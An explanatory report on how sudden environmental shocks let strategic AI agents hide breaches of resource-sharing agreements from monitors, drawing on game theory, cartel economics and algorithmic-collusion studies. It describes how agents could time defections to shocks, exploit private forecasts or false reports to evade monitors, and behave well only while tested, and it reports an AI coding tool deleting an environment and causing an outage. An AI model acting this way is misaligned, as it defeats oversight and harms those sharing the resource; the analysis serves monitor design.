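# Environmental shocks as cover for defection by strategic AI agents

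## How a change in conditions can hide a breach

Many agreements limit what each party may take or do, and most need someone to monitor compliance. Fishing quotas, pollution permits and loan covenants work this way, as would a limit on the electricity, water or computing time that a group of AI agents may use. (An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one.) The monitor compares what a party does with what it normally does and looks more closely when the two differ. This works tolerably well while conditions are stable. When conditions change suddenly, honest parties change their behaviour too, so a party that breaks the agreement then looks much like the others.

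Economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with firms in mind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, gives reasons to study it in AI agents too. Groups of agents that adapt their strategies to events already trade financial assets, and Hammond and colleagues expect them to move into energy management and transport networks. Some agents will have information that others lack, and a selfish agent has reason to guard it because it is strategically valuable. Hammond and colleagues add that failures of this sort come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not fix them by default. The survey covers hidden information and unstable conditions separately, while the problem examined here arises when both are present.

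### Fifty farms and one reservoir

Suppose fifty farms draw on one reservoir, and each uses an AI agent to run its pumps. The farmers have agreed that each farm may take up to 100 cubic metres a day, or up to 150 if its crop would otherwise die. A program reads the meter on every pump but not the farms' own soil sensors.

The *state* is the set of external conditions that determine which behaviour is appropriate. In this example, it is how dry each farm's soil is, how hot the week is and how much water the reservoir holds. A *shock* is a sudden change in the state that the agent did not cause, such as a heatwave. *Defection* means breaking the agreement for private gain, as when an agent takes 150 cubic metres on wet soil to grow a thirstier and more profitable crop. *Legitimate adaptation* is a change of behaviour that the agreement allows in the current state, or that the other parties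 would accept if they knew the state. Taking 150 cubic metres to save a dying crop is legitimate adaptation, but the meter reading is the same as for the defection.

The *monitor* watches the agents and decides when to investigate or punish. It may be a person, an institution, a program or the other agents. Its *baseline* is the behaviour it treats as normal, such as each pump's average over the past month. A *false alarm* occurs when the monitor treats legitimate adaptation as defection. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) found in simulations that a fixed baseline flags agents that have legitimately learned something, while one that follows recent behaviour misses agents that defect gradually.

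One part of the state, the water left in the reservoir, depends on what the agents do. Researchers who test AI agents on shared resources include this dependence in their tests. In the resource game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), overuse lowers the stock available in later rounds, and a single round in which everyone defects permanently empties a full stock. By the definition above, such a collapse is not a shock to the group that caused it, but an agent trying to hide its overuse could still describe it as one.

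### What an alarm is worth

Some invented figures let us calculate how much cover a heatwave gives. Suppose 2% of agents defect in a given period, and a defector draws far above its baseline 90% of the time. An honest agent does so 1% of the time in calm conditions and 40% of the time in a shock.

| Out of 1,000 agents | Calm | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 20 | 20 |
| Defectors with unusual behaviour | 18 | 18 |
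| Honest agents | 980 | 980 |
| Honest agents with unusual behaviour | 9.8 | 392 |
| Chance that an agent with unusual behaviour is a defector | 18 in 27.8, about 65% | 18 in 410, about 4% |

The last row uses Bayes' rule to divide the unusual readings from defectors by all the unusual readings. The result differs between the columns because the number of honest agents who stand out has changed. The defectors are no better at hiding, since 18 out of 20 stand out in both columns.

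The 4% figure assumes a monitor that accounts for the heatwave but has no data on how dry each farm's soil is. A monitor with no information about the heatwave does worse. If one period in ten is a shock, honest agents show unusual behaviour 4.9% of the time on average. On seeing unusual behaviour, such a monitor would put the chance of defection at about 27% whatever the weather, which is far too low in calm periods and far too high during a shock.

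Computer security has long faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, because intruders are so rare among users that even a modest rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains the operator's dilemma, which is that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. For the reservoir's monitor, a shock suddenly turns this from a tolerable problem into a bad one.

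The monitor has two possible remedies, and neither helps much. The first is to be more suspicious during shocks, on the grounds that defectors prefer them. The table uses a 2% defection rate in both columns, which is wrong if agents choose when to defect. Suppose every defector waits for the one period in ten that brings a shock, so that the rate there is 20%. An alarm during a shock then has a 36% chance of being correct, which is an improvement, but the accused agent is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. About 45% of all agents would have to defect during a shock before an alarm there was as likely to be correct as one in the calm column.

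The monitor could also wait for more readings. In calm conditions, one high reading multiplies the odds of defection by 90. In a shock it multiplies them by only 2.25, so the monitor needs about six in a row from the same agent to be as confident. Six would be enough only if the readings were independent, and they are not. Soil that is dry on Monday is usually dry on Tuesday, so an honest farm in trouble can easily produce six high readings in a row.

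### Why agents keep to a limit at all

An agent that could gain by taking more water today may hold back because of how others might respond tomorrow. Game theorists study this with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can see what happened before. Each round is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* article explains that repetition lets players answer a defection in one round with defections in later ones.

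Whether that threat works depends on how much the later rounds matter to the player. The *discount factor* measures this. It is a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay, so at 0.9 a payoff of 100 counts as 90 one round later and 81 two rounds later. In *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham list questions for the player, including whether the others will punish misbehaviour and whether the player cares. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues, so it can be low even for a software agent that isn't impatient, such as one whose operator may replace it next month.

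Suppose keeping to the reservoir's limit is worth 3 a week to a farm, and breaking it is worth 5 in the week of the breach. If the others respond by abandoning the limit, every farm gets 1 a week from then on. A punished farm therefore loses 2 a week starting the next week. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 18, compared with a gain of 2 from the breach. The threat deters breaches even if the monitor is rather poor, because a farm gains from breaking the limit only when the chance of punishment is below 2 in 18, or about 11%.

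Suppose extra water is worth more during the heatwave, so that the breach gains 6 instead of 2. The chance of punishment then has to reach 33% to deter it. But a monitor that punishes only when defection is more likely than not will punish 90% of breaches in calm conditions and, on the figures in the table, none during the shock. Even a very patient agent can therefore defect, since patience only matters if punishment might follow.

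Cooperation also depends on nobody knowing when the game will end. If the players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it because no punishment can follow. Players then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia article notes that in practice, people in long games of known length mostly cooperate until the final few rounds. But defection in those final rounds is enough to cause trouble at the reservoir if only one agent has worked out that the water will run out in August.

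### Three kinds of private information

*Private information* means facts about the state, or about when it will change, that the agent has and the monitor lacks. It comes in three forms, which defeat different monitors.

An agent that knows the current state can defeat a monitor that watches only actions, such as the meter-reading program, because any level of use the program flags has an innocent explanation it cannot rule out. If the program also has the soil readings, the agent loses most of its cover, since using 150 cubic metres on wet soil is a breach in any weather. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, show how such a check can run continuously. Their test places imaginary bets against the hypothesis that the agents are behaving as they should. The bettor cannot expect to make money if the hypothesis is true, but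 the winnings build up if it is false. The monitor raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold, which is chosen to keep the risk of a false alarm below a set level however long the test runs. One version compares behaviour with a specified policy in an environment whose state changes. For this, the monitor needs a policy that covers the states that occur and readings that the agent cannot tamper with.

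An agent may instead know when the state will change, which helps it even against a monitor with good readings if they arrive late. Suppose the soil data come in once a week, and one agent has a forecast that puts the heatwave on Thursday. It can start taking 150 on Wednesday, and its week will look almost the same as its neighbours'. With fast software, even a short delay can matter. Hammond and colleagues recall the flash crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another faster than people could. With live readings, the monitor would catch the Wednesday draw. Live readings would do less to deter the agent that foresees August, which loses little when caught because it expects little from the agreement anyway.

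The agent may also be the only source of information about the state, so a monitor that asks the agent about it cannot check the answer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tests language models in this situation. Four agents share a resource, and one of them, the king, sees how much is left and announces a figure to the others, which may be false. The others decide how much to take knowing only that figure, and then the king takes as much as it likes from what remains.

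Reports that nobody can check hurt honest agents too. Hammond and colleagues use the economist George Akerlof's example of a used car. The seller of a good car would like to prove that it is good, but the buyer cannot take the seller's word for it, so the sale may fall through even though both want it. A farm whose crop really is dying is in the same position as the seller. The remedy is *state verification*, which means establishing the true state from evidence that does not depend on the agent's word, usually at a cost. The buyer hires a mechanic, and the monitor sends someone to look at the soil if it expects to find enough breaches to justify the trip. In theory, it is better still if agents can prove their own state cheaply, because those with a good case will come forward with proof and the monitor can become suspicious of those who don't. That argument fails when proof is expensive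 or honest agents have other reasons to keep their data private.

### Choosing the moment, or failing at it

An agent might also take too much water by mistake. Machine-learning systems often perform badly in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and a heatwave may be such a condition. An agent trained on ten mild summers could misjudge how much water its crop needs and drain its share of the reservoir without planning to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives a comparable case, in which a badly configured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's servers with requests, although its operator intended no harm. To the company receiving the requests, the overload could just as well be deliberate.

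A threat of punishment can deter an agent that times its breach to a change in conditions, but not one that fails because it doesn't understand the new conditions. That agent needs retraining, or a person to take over the pumps.

An agent that misbehaves only under new conditions may be failing honestly, but a strategic agent also waits for new conditions, so good behaviour under stable conditions doesn't settle which it is. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misbehaviour in AI agents, borrows the fraud triangle from the study of human financial crime. The fraud triangle holds that a person commits fraud given a pressure, an opportunity and a way to rationalise it. How far this applies to software is an open question. If it applies at all, a shock supplies both pressure and opportunity when an incompetent agent is also most likely to go wrong.

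*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) provides the best evidence of how hard the distinction is to make in practice. It reports 698 incidents, between October 2025 and March 2026, of apparent scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user does not share) or related behaviour, found in more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X. In one of the more serious cases, a coding tool at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The most harmful incidents were the hardest to attribute to strategy, because misread instructions or a failure to foresee consequences could explain them as well or better. The incidents were not selected for involving a shock, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents exploit one. They do show that even investigators with the transcript, which is much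 more informative than a meter reading, often cannot tell whether an agent acted strategically or made a mistake.

The agent's written reasoning does not settle the question either, because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues caution, a model's stated reasoning does not reliably reflect what produced its action. A controlled comparison is more likely to settle it. The same agent goes through the same heatwave twice, once with the soil readings visible to the monitor and once with them hidden. An agent that is merely confused should make much the same mistakes both times, and some of them should leave its own crop short of water. An agent that takes the extra water only when the monitor cannot see the soil readings is responding to the monitor. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it ends.

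## A cartel that cannot see demand

The reservoir's monitor punishes only when defection is more likely than not, so during a heatwave it punishes nobody. A monitor could instead punish after every bad outcome, whatever the cause. Economists have studied that rule in cartels, which are groups of firms that keep prices high by agreeing to sell less than they would in competition.

Cooperation within a cartel harms its customers, so a firm that secretly breaks the agreement benefits them. This report uses the cartel only to illustrate the problem of detecting defection. Its members must deter cheating they cannot see, in a market where cheating and a fall in demand both lower the price.

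### The trigger price

The economist George Stigler thought that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to a cartel that faced no new competitors. Green and Porter (1984) modeled this problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Several firms sell an identical product, and each chooses how much to produce in each period. The price depends on their total output and on a random shock to demand. Each firm knows the price and its own output, but not the shock or its rivals' output. A low price could therefore come from weak demand or from a rival's overproduction.

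The firms respond with a *trigger strategy*, a rule that starts punishment when an observed outcome crosses a set threshold, in this case a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each firm produces its share of a restricted total. When the price falls below it, all the firms switch for a fixed number of periods to the larger output that each would choose in ordinary competition. Profits are low for everyone during this price war, and then the firms return to the restricted output.

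For the agreement to hold, a firm's gain from producing slightly more must equal the added risk of setting off a war multiplied by what the war would cost the firm. Green and Porter note that the cartel does best if it restricts output less than a monopolist would. It gives up some profit in normal periods, but its members are less tempted to cheat, so wars can be rarer and shorter. By the same logic, the farmers might find a limit of 110 cubic metres easier to enforce than one of 100.

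If the agreement works, no firm overproduces, and each can work out that the others are keeping to their shares. The firms therefore know that a low price is due to weak demand, but they start a price war anyway. If they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it. Once the war has begun, no firm can gain by holding back alone, since the others are already producing more.

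A monitor that punished only when cheating was probable would never punish anyone in this cartel, because the probability that a firm cheated, given a low price, is zero. The agreement would then collapse, because the firms are deterred by the certainty that a low price leads to a price war. To maintain that certainty, they have to start a price war even when the low price was caused by bad luck.

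Two features of the model limit how far its results apply to the reservoir. First, the firms cannot single out a suspect, so they can only punish everyone, whereas the reservoir's monitor reads each pump separately and could cut off one farm. Second, cheating is hidden only by the other firms' ignorance of demand, and the cheating firm knows no more about demand than they do. A firm that could foresee weak demand might overproduce in that period without making a price war more likely, since the weak demand would trigger one anyway.

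### How long a war must last

Economists teach a simpler version in which the length of the price war can be calculated. In the version from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022), two firms sell the same product and set prices instead of quantities. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or divide equally if the prices are the same. In each period, no customers come with probability α. Neither firm sees the other's price, so a firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether there were no customers or its rival undercut it.

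Both firms start at the monopoly price, which earns a total profit of π, or π/2 each. After any period in which a firm earns nothing, both charge no more than their costs for T periods, and so make no profit. Then they return to the monopoly price. (A firm that undercuts knows that its rival sold nothing, so both know when the war starts.) Let δ be the discount factor, V the value of the agreement to one firm at the start of a normal period, and W its value at the start of a war. Then:

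V = (1−α)(π/2 + δV) + αδW

W = δ^T V

The first equation covers a normal period. If customers come, the firm earns its half and the next period is normal too, but if nobody comes, a war begins. The second equation describes a war as T periods without profit followed by a normal period.

Now suppose one firm charges a penny less than the monopoly price. If there are customers, it takes all of them and earns almost π. Whether or not they come, the rival sells nothing and a war follows. Undercutting is therefore worth (1−α)π + δW. The agreement holds if V is at least that much, which simplifies to:

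δ(V − W) ≥ π/2

What the firm loses by starting a war must be at least as large as the extra half of the profit that it takes by undercutting. The probability α has cancelled out of this line, because undercutting changes nothing in a period without customers. It still matters through V, since the agreement is worth less when the market often vanishes. Solving the two equations for V gives:

V = (1−α)(π/2) / (1 − (1−α)δ − αδ^(T+1))

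Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the condition for the agreement to hold:

2(1−α)δ + (2α−1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1

When α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, a one-period price war makes the left side 0.972. The agreement fails because a firm that cheated would lose only about 74% of what it gained. With a two-period war, the left side is 1.037 and the firm would lose about 131% of its gain, which is enough to deter cheating. A three-period war would also deter cheating, but it would cost honest firms more because they have to start a price war after every period without customers.

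The uncertainty also requires the firms to be more patient. When firms can see one another's prices, N firms can keep the monopoly price if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, or 0.5 for two firms, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. With α = 0.1, even the threat of a permanent price war works only if δ is at least 0.56.

The table applies the condition to other values of α, keeping δ at 0.9. The last column compares the value of the agreement with what two firms would earn if they could trust each other and never had price wars.

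| Chance that the market vanishes (α) | Shortest war that deters cheating | Share of periods spent at war | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 periods | 17% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 2 periods | 29% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 4 periods | 55% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 8 periods | 76% | 33% |
| 0.5 | none | – | – |

At α = 0.5 the second term of the condition is zero, so T drops out and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1. No discount factor below 1 satisfies it, however long the price war lasts. Even a permanent war, the worst threat available, would not deter cheating. Under that threat, two honest firms can expect, on average, one more profitable period before an empty market ends their cooperation for good. A firm that cheats gives up its half of the profit from that future period and gains the other firm's half today, which is worth more. When α is above 0.5, the agreement is worth even less and the condition still fails.

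Frequent shocks therefore hide breaches and also subject honest firms to punishment so often that the agreement is no longer worth keeping, and then a threat to end it deters nobody. Forgiving some of the empty periods would spare honest firms, but it would also let a cheat sometimes pass as unlucky. The limit of one half applies to this version of the model, in which a shock looks exactly like a breach. Where a shock only partly resembles one, an agreement can survive much more frequent shocks.

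### The railways of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought their assumptions fitted a real cartel well, the Joint Executive Committee, a group of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal at the time, and the press published its figures every week. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, describe how it set official rates and allotted each railway a share of the traffic.

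Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of these data to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the price movements. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between cooperation and price war. He didn't trust the press reports of when the wars took place, so he inferred the dates from the prices. He estimated that the railways cooperated in 246 of the 328 weeks. Green and Porter calculate that figures close to his imply a war about once a year, lasting ten weeks.

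The dates are somewhat disputed. Mariuzzo and Walsh count 203 cooperative weeks from the press reports and 251, close to Porter's total, from a Senate report of 1893. When they re-estimated his model, rates were about 44% higher in cooperative weeks using the press dates and about 87% higher using the inferred dates, other things being equal. Some of that difference may be an artefact, since a method that identifies wars by unexpectedly low prices will find low prices during wars.

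Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, reexamined the data to look for causes of the railways' price wars, including secret price cuts. As Mariuzzo and Walsh recount, he used individual railways' traffic to construct four possible signs of cheating, such as an unusually large market share for one railway. He found little evidence that these signs set off wars, and better evidence that random shocks to demand did. He concluded that the estimates give Green and Porter's theory "some support". Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result with new data on grain prices. In their analysis, the cartel broke down after traders misjudged the price of grain in New York, a shock from outside the cartel.

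One would expect this pattern if the railways were punishing bad luck, but it would look roughly the same if a railway had cheated when weak demand gave it cover. A large secret discount should have drawn traffic to the railway that offered it, so Ellison's failure to find unusual market shares is evidence against large-scale cheating. Small or brief discounts are harder to rule out. The railways' managers could have settled the matter, but they had good reason to keep quiet.

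### Players who do not forgive

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher knows who cheated. In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas paired 288 students to play firms in 33 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, demand had a 60% chance of being medium, a 20% chance of being high and a 20% chance of being low. Each student chose either a low output, which meant cooperating, or a high output, which meant defecting.

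Some students learned the state of demand after each round, so they could work out what their partner had done. Others saw only their own profit, and Rojas had designed the payoffs to make the partner's choice ambiguous. In one version, a student who cooperated and earned 2.10 could not tell whether their partner had cooperated when demand was low or cheated when demand was medium. In that version, both partners cooperated in 59% of rounds when they could work out each other's choices, and in 31% when they could not. In a version with less to gain from cheating, the figures were 71% and 41%. Since the two groups differed only in what they learned after each round, this is clean evidence that uncertainty about demand makes cooperation harder.

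The students reacted to low prices, but not in the way Green and Porter's firms do. Rojas compared their choices with the predictions for price wars of different lengths, and short wars followed by a return to cooperation fitted worse than permanent or very long ones. In the version with less temptation, a three-round war, which the theory allows, predicted only about half of the outcomes correctly, while a permanent war predicted 62%. An 18-round war did almost exactly as well as a permanent one, since the two are hard to tell apart with so few rounds.

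Rojas takes this as a reason to doubt that the railways' temporary wars are evidence for the theory. The doubt is fair, but the railways had a committee that could announce new rates and tell everyone when to start again. The students could send only one message, chosen from a fixed menu before play began, so a student who wanted to end a war had to cooperate first and hope that the partner would follow. Green and Porter assume that the firms have made an explicit agreement, because a scheme with a trigger price and a fixed length of war takes so much coordination. For an agreement such as the one at the reservoir, it would be prudent to write down when a punishment ends, because otherwise a single dry week might finish the agreement.

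### Programs that learn to punish

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) replaced the firms with simple programs that learn by Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible action in each situation. It starts by acting at random, corrects an estimate after each result, and gradually shifts to the actions with the highest estimates.

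In the simulated market, two programs each chose one of 15 output levels every period and discounted future profits by a factor of 0.95 per period. Demand was slightly above or slightly below average with equal probability. Each program received only the previous period's price, could not communicate and was not instructed to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 consecutive periods.

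Under competition, each program would have produced 100 units and earned an average profit of 10,000 per period. Under perfect collusion, each would have produced 75 units and earned 11,250, while customers paid an average price of 150 instead of 100. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between these two profits the programs gained. They repeated the experiment with fixed demand, and with programs that could see each other's past output.

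| What the program sees | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past output | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the past price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

In the left-hand column, demand is fixed, so a program can work out its rival's output exactly from the price. Random demand lowers the programs' result by 4.4 points if they see each other's output and by 13.4 points if they see only the price. The extra loss of about 9 points comes from being unable to tell a shock from a breach. In a further test with five levels of demand, ranging from a sixth below the average to a sixth above it, that extra loss roughly doubled, but the programs still achieved 72%. These results suggest that hiding firms' output from one another would not be enough to stop collusion.

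The programs had learned to punish overproduction. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to overproduce, the other raised its own output, and after several periods both returned to their earlier levels. They did the same after a fall in demand that neither had caused. This matches Green and Porter's reasoning, although nobody had programmed the behavior in.

The programs remembered only the last price, so they could not count the periods of a price war, but they could still end one. The lower the last price, the more they produced. A large fall in price set off a strong response, which left the price somewhat higher in the next period. The next response was therefore weaker, and so on until the price was back to normal. Unlike Rojas's students, the programs returned to cooperation without any means of agreeing on a date, but they had far more practice. In the sessions that Calvano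 and colleagues plot, the programs' output was still falling after hundreds of thousands of periods.

Demand was low in half of all periods, the frequency at which no agreement was possible in the two-firm calculation. The programs still colluded here because the shocks were small and only partly resembled cheating. At just under half of the possible prices, a program could not be sure of its rival's output. It could infer that output from the remaining prices, at the top and bottom of the range.

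The programs also punished overproduction less harshly when a demand shock could explain the low price. A program that overproduced when demand was high met a milder response than one that did so when demand was low, because the price fell only to a level that weak demand could have produced without any cheating. When demand was already low, overproduction pushed the price below what a shock alone could have caused. The best time to cheat was therefore when demand was high, but the programs could not choose that time. The researchers imposed the breach, and demand in each period was independent of the last, so a program had no way to predict demand when it set its output.

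## Sellers that can predict demand

Many real sellers, unlike the programs of Calvano and colleagues, can predict when demand will be high. A hotel knows about a conference months ahead, and forecasting software gives smaller firms some of the same foresight. A seller with a good forecast can choose when to cheat. If its rivals have no forecast, they also can't tell whether it had a good reason for its actions.

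### The temptation of a boom

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, studied a cartel whose members all see current demand before they set prices and see each other's prices afterwards, so they notice any undercutting at once. Even so, they find it hardest to cooperate when demand is high, because undercutting then brings a larger immediate gain, while the future profit a cheat loses depends on average future demand.

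The condition comes from *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), the working paper that preceded the article. Suppose N firms sell the same product at the monopoly price, and each earns π(s) in state s. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost Nπ(s), a gain of (N − 1)π(s). From then on all the firms compete without restraint, which costs the cheat K, the present value of its share of future cartel profits. It keeps to the agreement if:

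(N − 1)π(s) ≤ K

The left side rises with demand. K is the same in every state because demand in one period carries no information about demand in the next.

Suppose two firms have a joint profit of 1 in a slump and 3 in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally likely. If they expect full cooperation from the next period on, each expects to earn an average of 1 per period, so K is δ/(1 − δ). In a slump, a firm earns 0.5 by cooperating and could gain another 0.5 by cheating. Cooperation survives if 0.5 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. In a boom, a firm could gain another 1.5 by cheating, so cooperation survives only if δ ≥ 0.6.

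The figure of 1/3 makes collusion look easier to sustain than it is. Firms with a discount factor (δ) of 0.4 have no reason to expect full cooperation later, because they know the next boom would end it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, show that two firms in a market of this kind cannot collude at all when δ is below 0.5.

When δ is between 0.5 and 0.6, the firms can keep the agreement stable by lowering the agreed price in booms. Suppose a boom brings three times as many customers, each willing to pay the same as in a slump. If the firms halve the price, a cheat still wins all the customers but earns half as much from each. Let joint profit be 1 in a slump and x in a boom. A firm that cheats in a boom gains an extra x/2, and each firm's share of future profit averages (1 + x)/4 per period, so the largest x at which neither firm gains by cheating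 is δ/(2 − 3δ).

| Discount factor | Joint profit in a boom | Boom price as a share of slump price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.55 | 1.57 | 52% |
| 0.58 | 2.23 | 74% |
| 0.60 | 3.00 | 100% |

The firms agreed to charge these low prices when demand is high, so what Rotemberg and Saloner call "price wars during booms" are not punishments. An outsider who saw only the prices might well conclude that the cartel had collapsed. The same reasoning favours a higher limit at the reservoir during a heatwave, when extra water is worth most, even for farms whose crops would survive without it.

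The result is strongest when one firm can serve the whole market at constant cost. If a firm that cheats soon runs out of capacity, it gains less from extra customers, and in some cases a boom makes cheating no more attractive as long as the agreed price doesn't change. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), whose work Ye (2025) reviews in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, found that at any given level of demand, cartel prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising. An agreement is particularly fragile when demand is high but every seller knows it will soon fall.

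Evidence from real cartels is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found support for their theory in American car prices in the 1950s, in the railways of the 1880s, and in cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy grew. Green and Porter cite the same railways as evidence for their own theory, and Sugaya and Wolitzky judge that later tests have mostly favoured it.

### When a better forecast hurts the cartel

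In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms know demand exactly. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) examines what happens as forecasts approach that accuracy. Better forecasts help colluding firms fit their prices to demand, but they also make undercutting more tempting when predicted demand is high. On balance, this can lower prices and benefit customers.

In the two-firm example, the temptation to defect grows as forecasts become more accurate. Suppose a forecast of a boom is right with probability q. After such a forecast, the firms expect a joint profit of 1 + 2q, and they can hold the full price only if their discount factor δ is at least (1 + 2q)/(3 + 2q). This minimum is 0.5 when the forecast is worthless (q = 0.5), 0.565 when it is right 80% of the time, and 0.6 when it is perfect. Firms with a discount factor of 0.55 can therefore hold the full price as long as their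 forecasts are right no more than about 72% of the time. If their forecasts are more accurate than that, they have to cut the price whenever they forecast a boom.

In that example, each firm sees what the other charged. Martin and Rasch (2022), in a paper also called *Collusion by Algorithm*, compared this case with one in which prices stay hidden. In their model, two firms face demand that is equally likely to be normal or zero, and both receive the same forecast before they act. Some customers are loyal to one firm, and the rest buy from the cheapest firm they know of. A firm that cheats must pay to advertise its lower price.

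When prices are visible, forecast accuracy does not affect cartel profits in this model. A more accurate forecast makes it more profitable to advertise a lower price, but it also makes competition fiercer after a breach, and the two effects cancel exactly.

When prices are hidden, a period without sales is ambiguous again, but the firms can use the forecast to decide when to be suspicious. They ignore such a period if the forecast was bad, because nobody would have paid to advertise. They start a price war only when the forecast was good and a firm sold nothing. A monitor with a forecast could likewise save effort by not investigating periods in which a breach would not have been profitable.

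Cartel profits are then U-shaped in forecast accuracy. In Martin and Rasch's numerical example, a firm that cheats by advertising a lower price just breaks even when forecasts are right 80% of the time, so no firm is tempted. When forecasts are perfect, the firms never start a price war by mistake. In between, cheating is tempting and forecasts sometimes fail, so the firms must fight some price wars when nobody has cheated. Profits are lowest at an accuracy of about 89%.

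The dip is only about 0.6% of profits by their formula. Accuracy matters much more to impatient firms because it can determine whether they can reach an agreement at all. With a discount factor of 0.69, the cartel in the same example cannot form until forecasts are right about 95% of the time, at which point profits jump by nearly 8% according to the formulas. Better forecasts can therefore help or harm cooperation when actions are hidden, depending on how good the forecasts already are.

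### An algorithm that keeps its clients in the dark

A cartel may prefer not to know about a boom in demand if knowing would tempt its members to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky examine a shared pricing algorithm that observes demand, which its clients cannot. To maximize the clients' joint profit, the algorithm decides what to disclose and recommends a price, which the clients are free to ignore.

In the example with profits of 1 and 3, the cartel could hold the full price in both slumps and booms if demand were hidden from the firms altogether. Each firm would expect a joint profit of 2 in every period, and at a discount factor of 0.55, cheating would gain it 1 and cost it 1.22. The firms would lose nothing by not knowing demand, because the best price in this example is the same in both states. Usually the best price depends on demand, so a seller who doesn't know demand will often charge the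 wrong price.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the best compromise is to reveal low demand and conceal high demand. When demand is below a cutoff, the algorithm discloses its exact level and recommends the monopoly price for that level. When demand is above the cutoff, the algorithm discloses only that demand is high and recommends the monopoly price for the average of the concealed levels. It sets the cutoff so that this average is the highest level of demand at which no seller is tempted to undercut the monopoly price.

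In an invented example, two sellers have no costs, and customers buy s − p units at price p. The demand level s is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200, and the discount factor is 0.582. Under the paper's formulas, the algorithm conceals every demand level above 160.

| Demand level | Monopoly price | Cartel price if sellers see demand | Cartel price if the algorithm conceals high demand |
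|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 170 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 180 | 90 | 71 | 90 |
| 200 | 100 | 53 | 90 |

When sellers see demand, the price collapses in the strongest booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict. Concealing demand from them prevents this collapse. At a demand level of 170, concealment also pushes the price above what a monopolist would charge, which costs the cartel some profit. The algorithm still sets this price because demand of 170 helps to disguise demand of 200. Overall, the sellers earn between 4% and 5% more than if they saw demand, while customers never pay less and often pay much more.

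At least one real cartel seems to have understood the principle. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner studied the Kumatori Contractors Cooperative, a bidding ring for public construction work. Sugaya and Wolitzky recount that the ring's director collected the detailed plans the town had given each bidder before the largest project was bid on. Without the plans, members would find it harder to estimate the cost of the work and judge how far they could profitably undercut the ring.

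The evidence about software is weaker. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to competing landlords using data it gathers from them. According to the complaint, RealPage advertised that its product helped clients avoid a "race to the bottom in down markets". Sugaya and Wolitzky think this fits their prediction that collusion works best when demand is low. But a company could make that claim about almost any software that keeps rents up, and the claim is not evidence that RealPage withheld anything from its clients.

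The result also depends on the market. In a revised version of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) find that the algorithm does best by disclosing everything when the sellers' products differ and demand is linear. Concealment can work only if the sellers have no forecast of their own.

A coordinator of AI agents could use the same method to protect an agreement that benefits the public. The reservoir's managers could announce that the week will be hot without saying how hot, so that no agent knows on which day it would gain most from breaking the agreement. However, honest agents would also be unable to prepare for conditions they don't know about.

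### Programs that see demand

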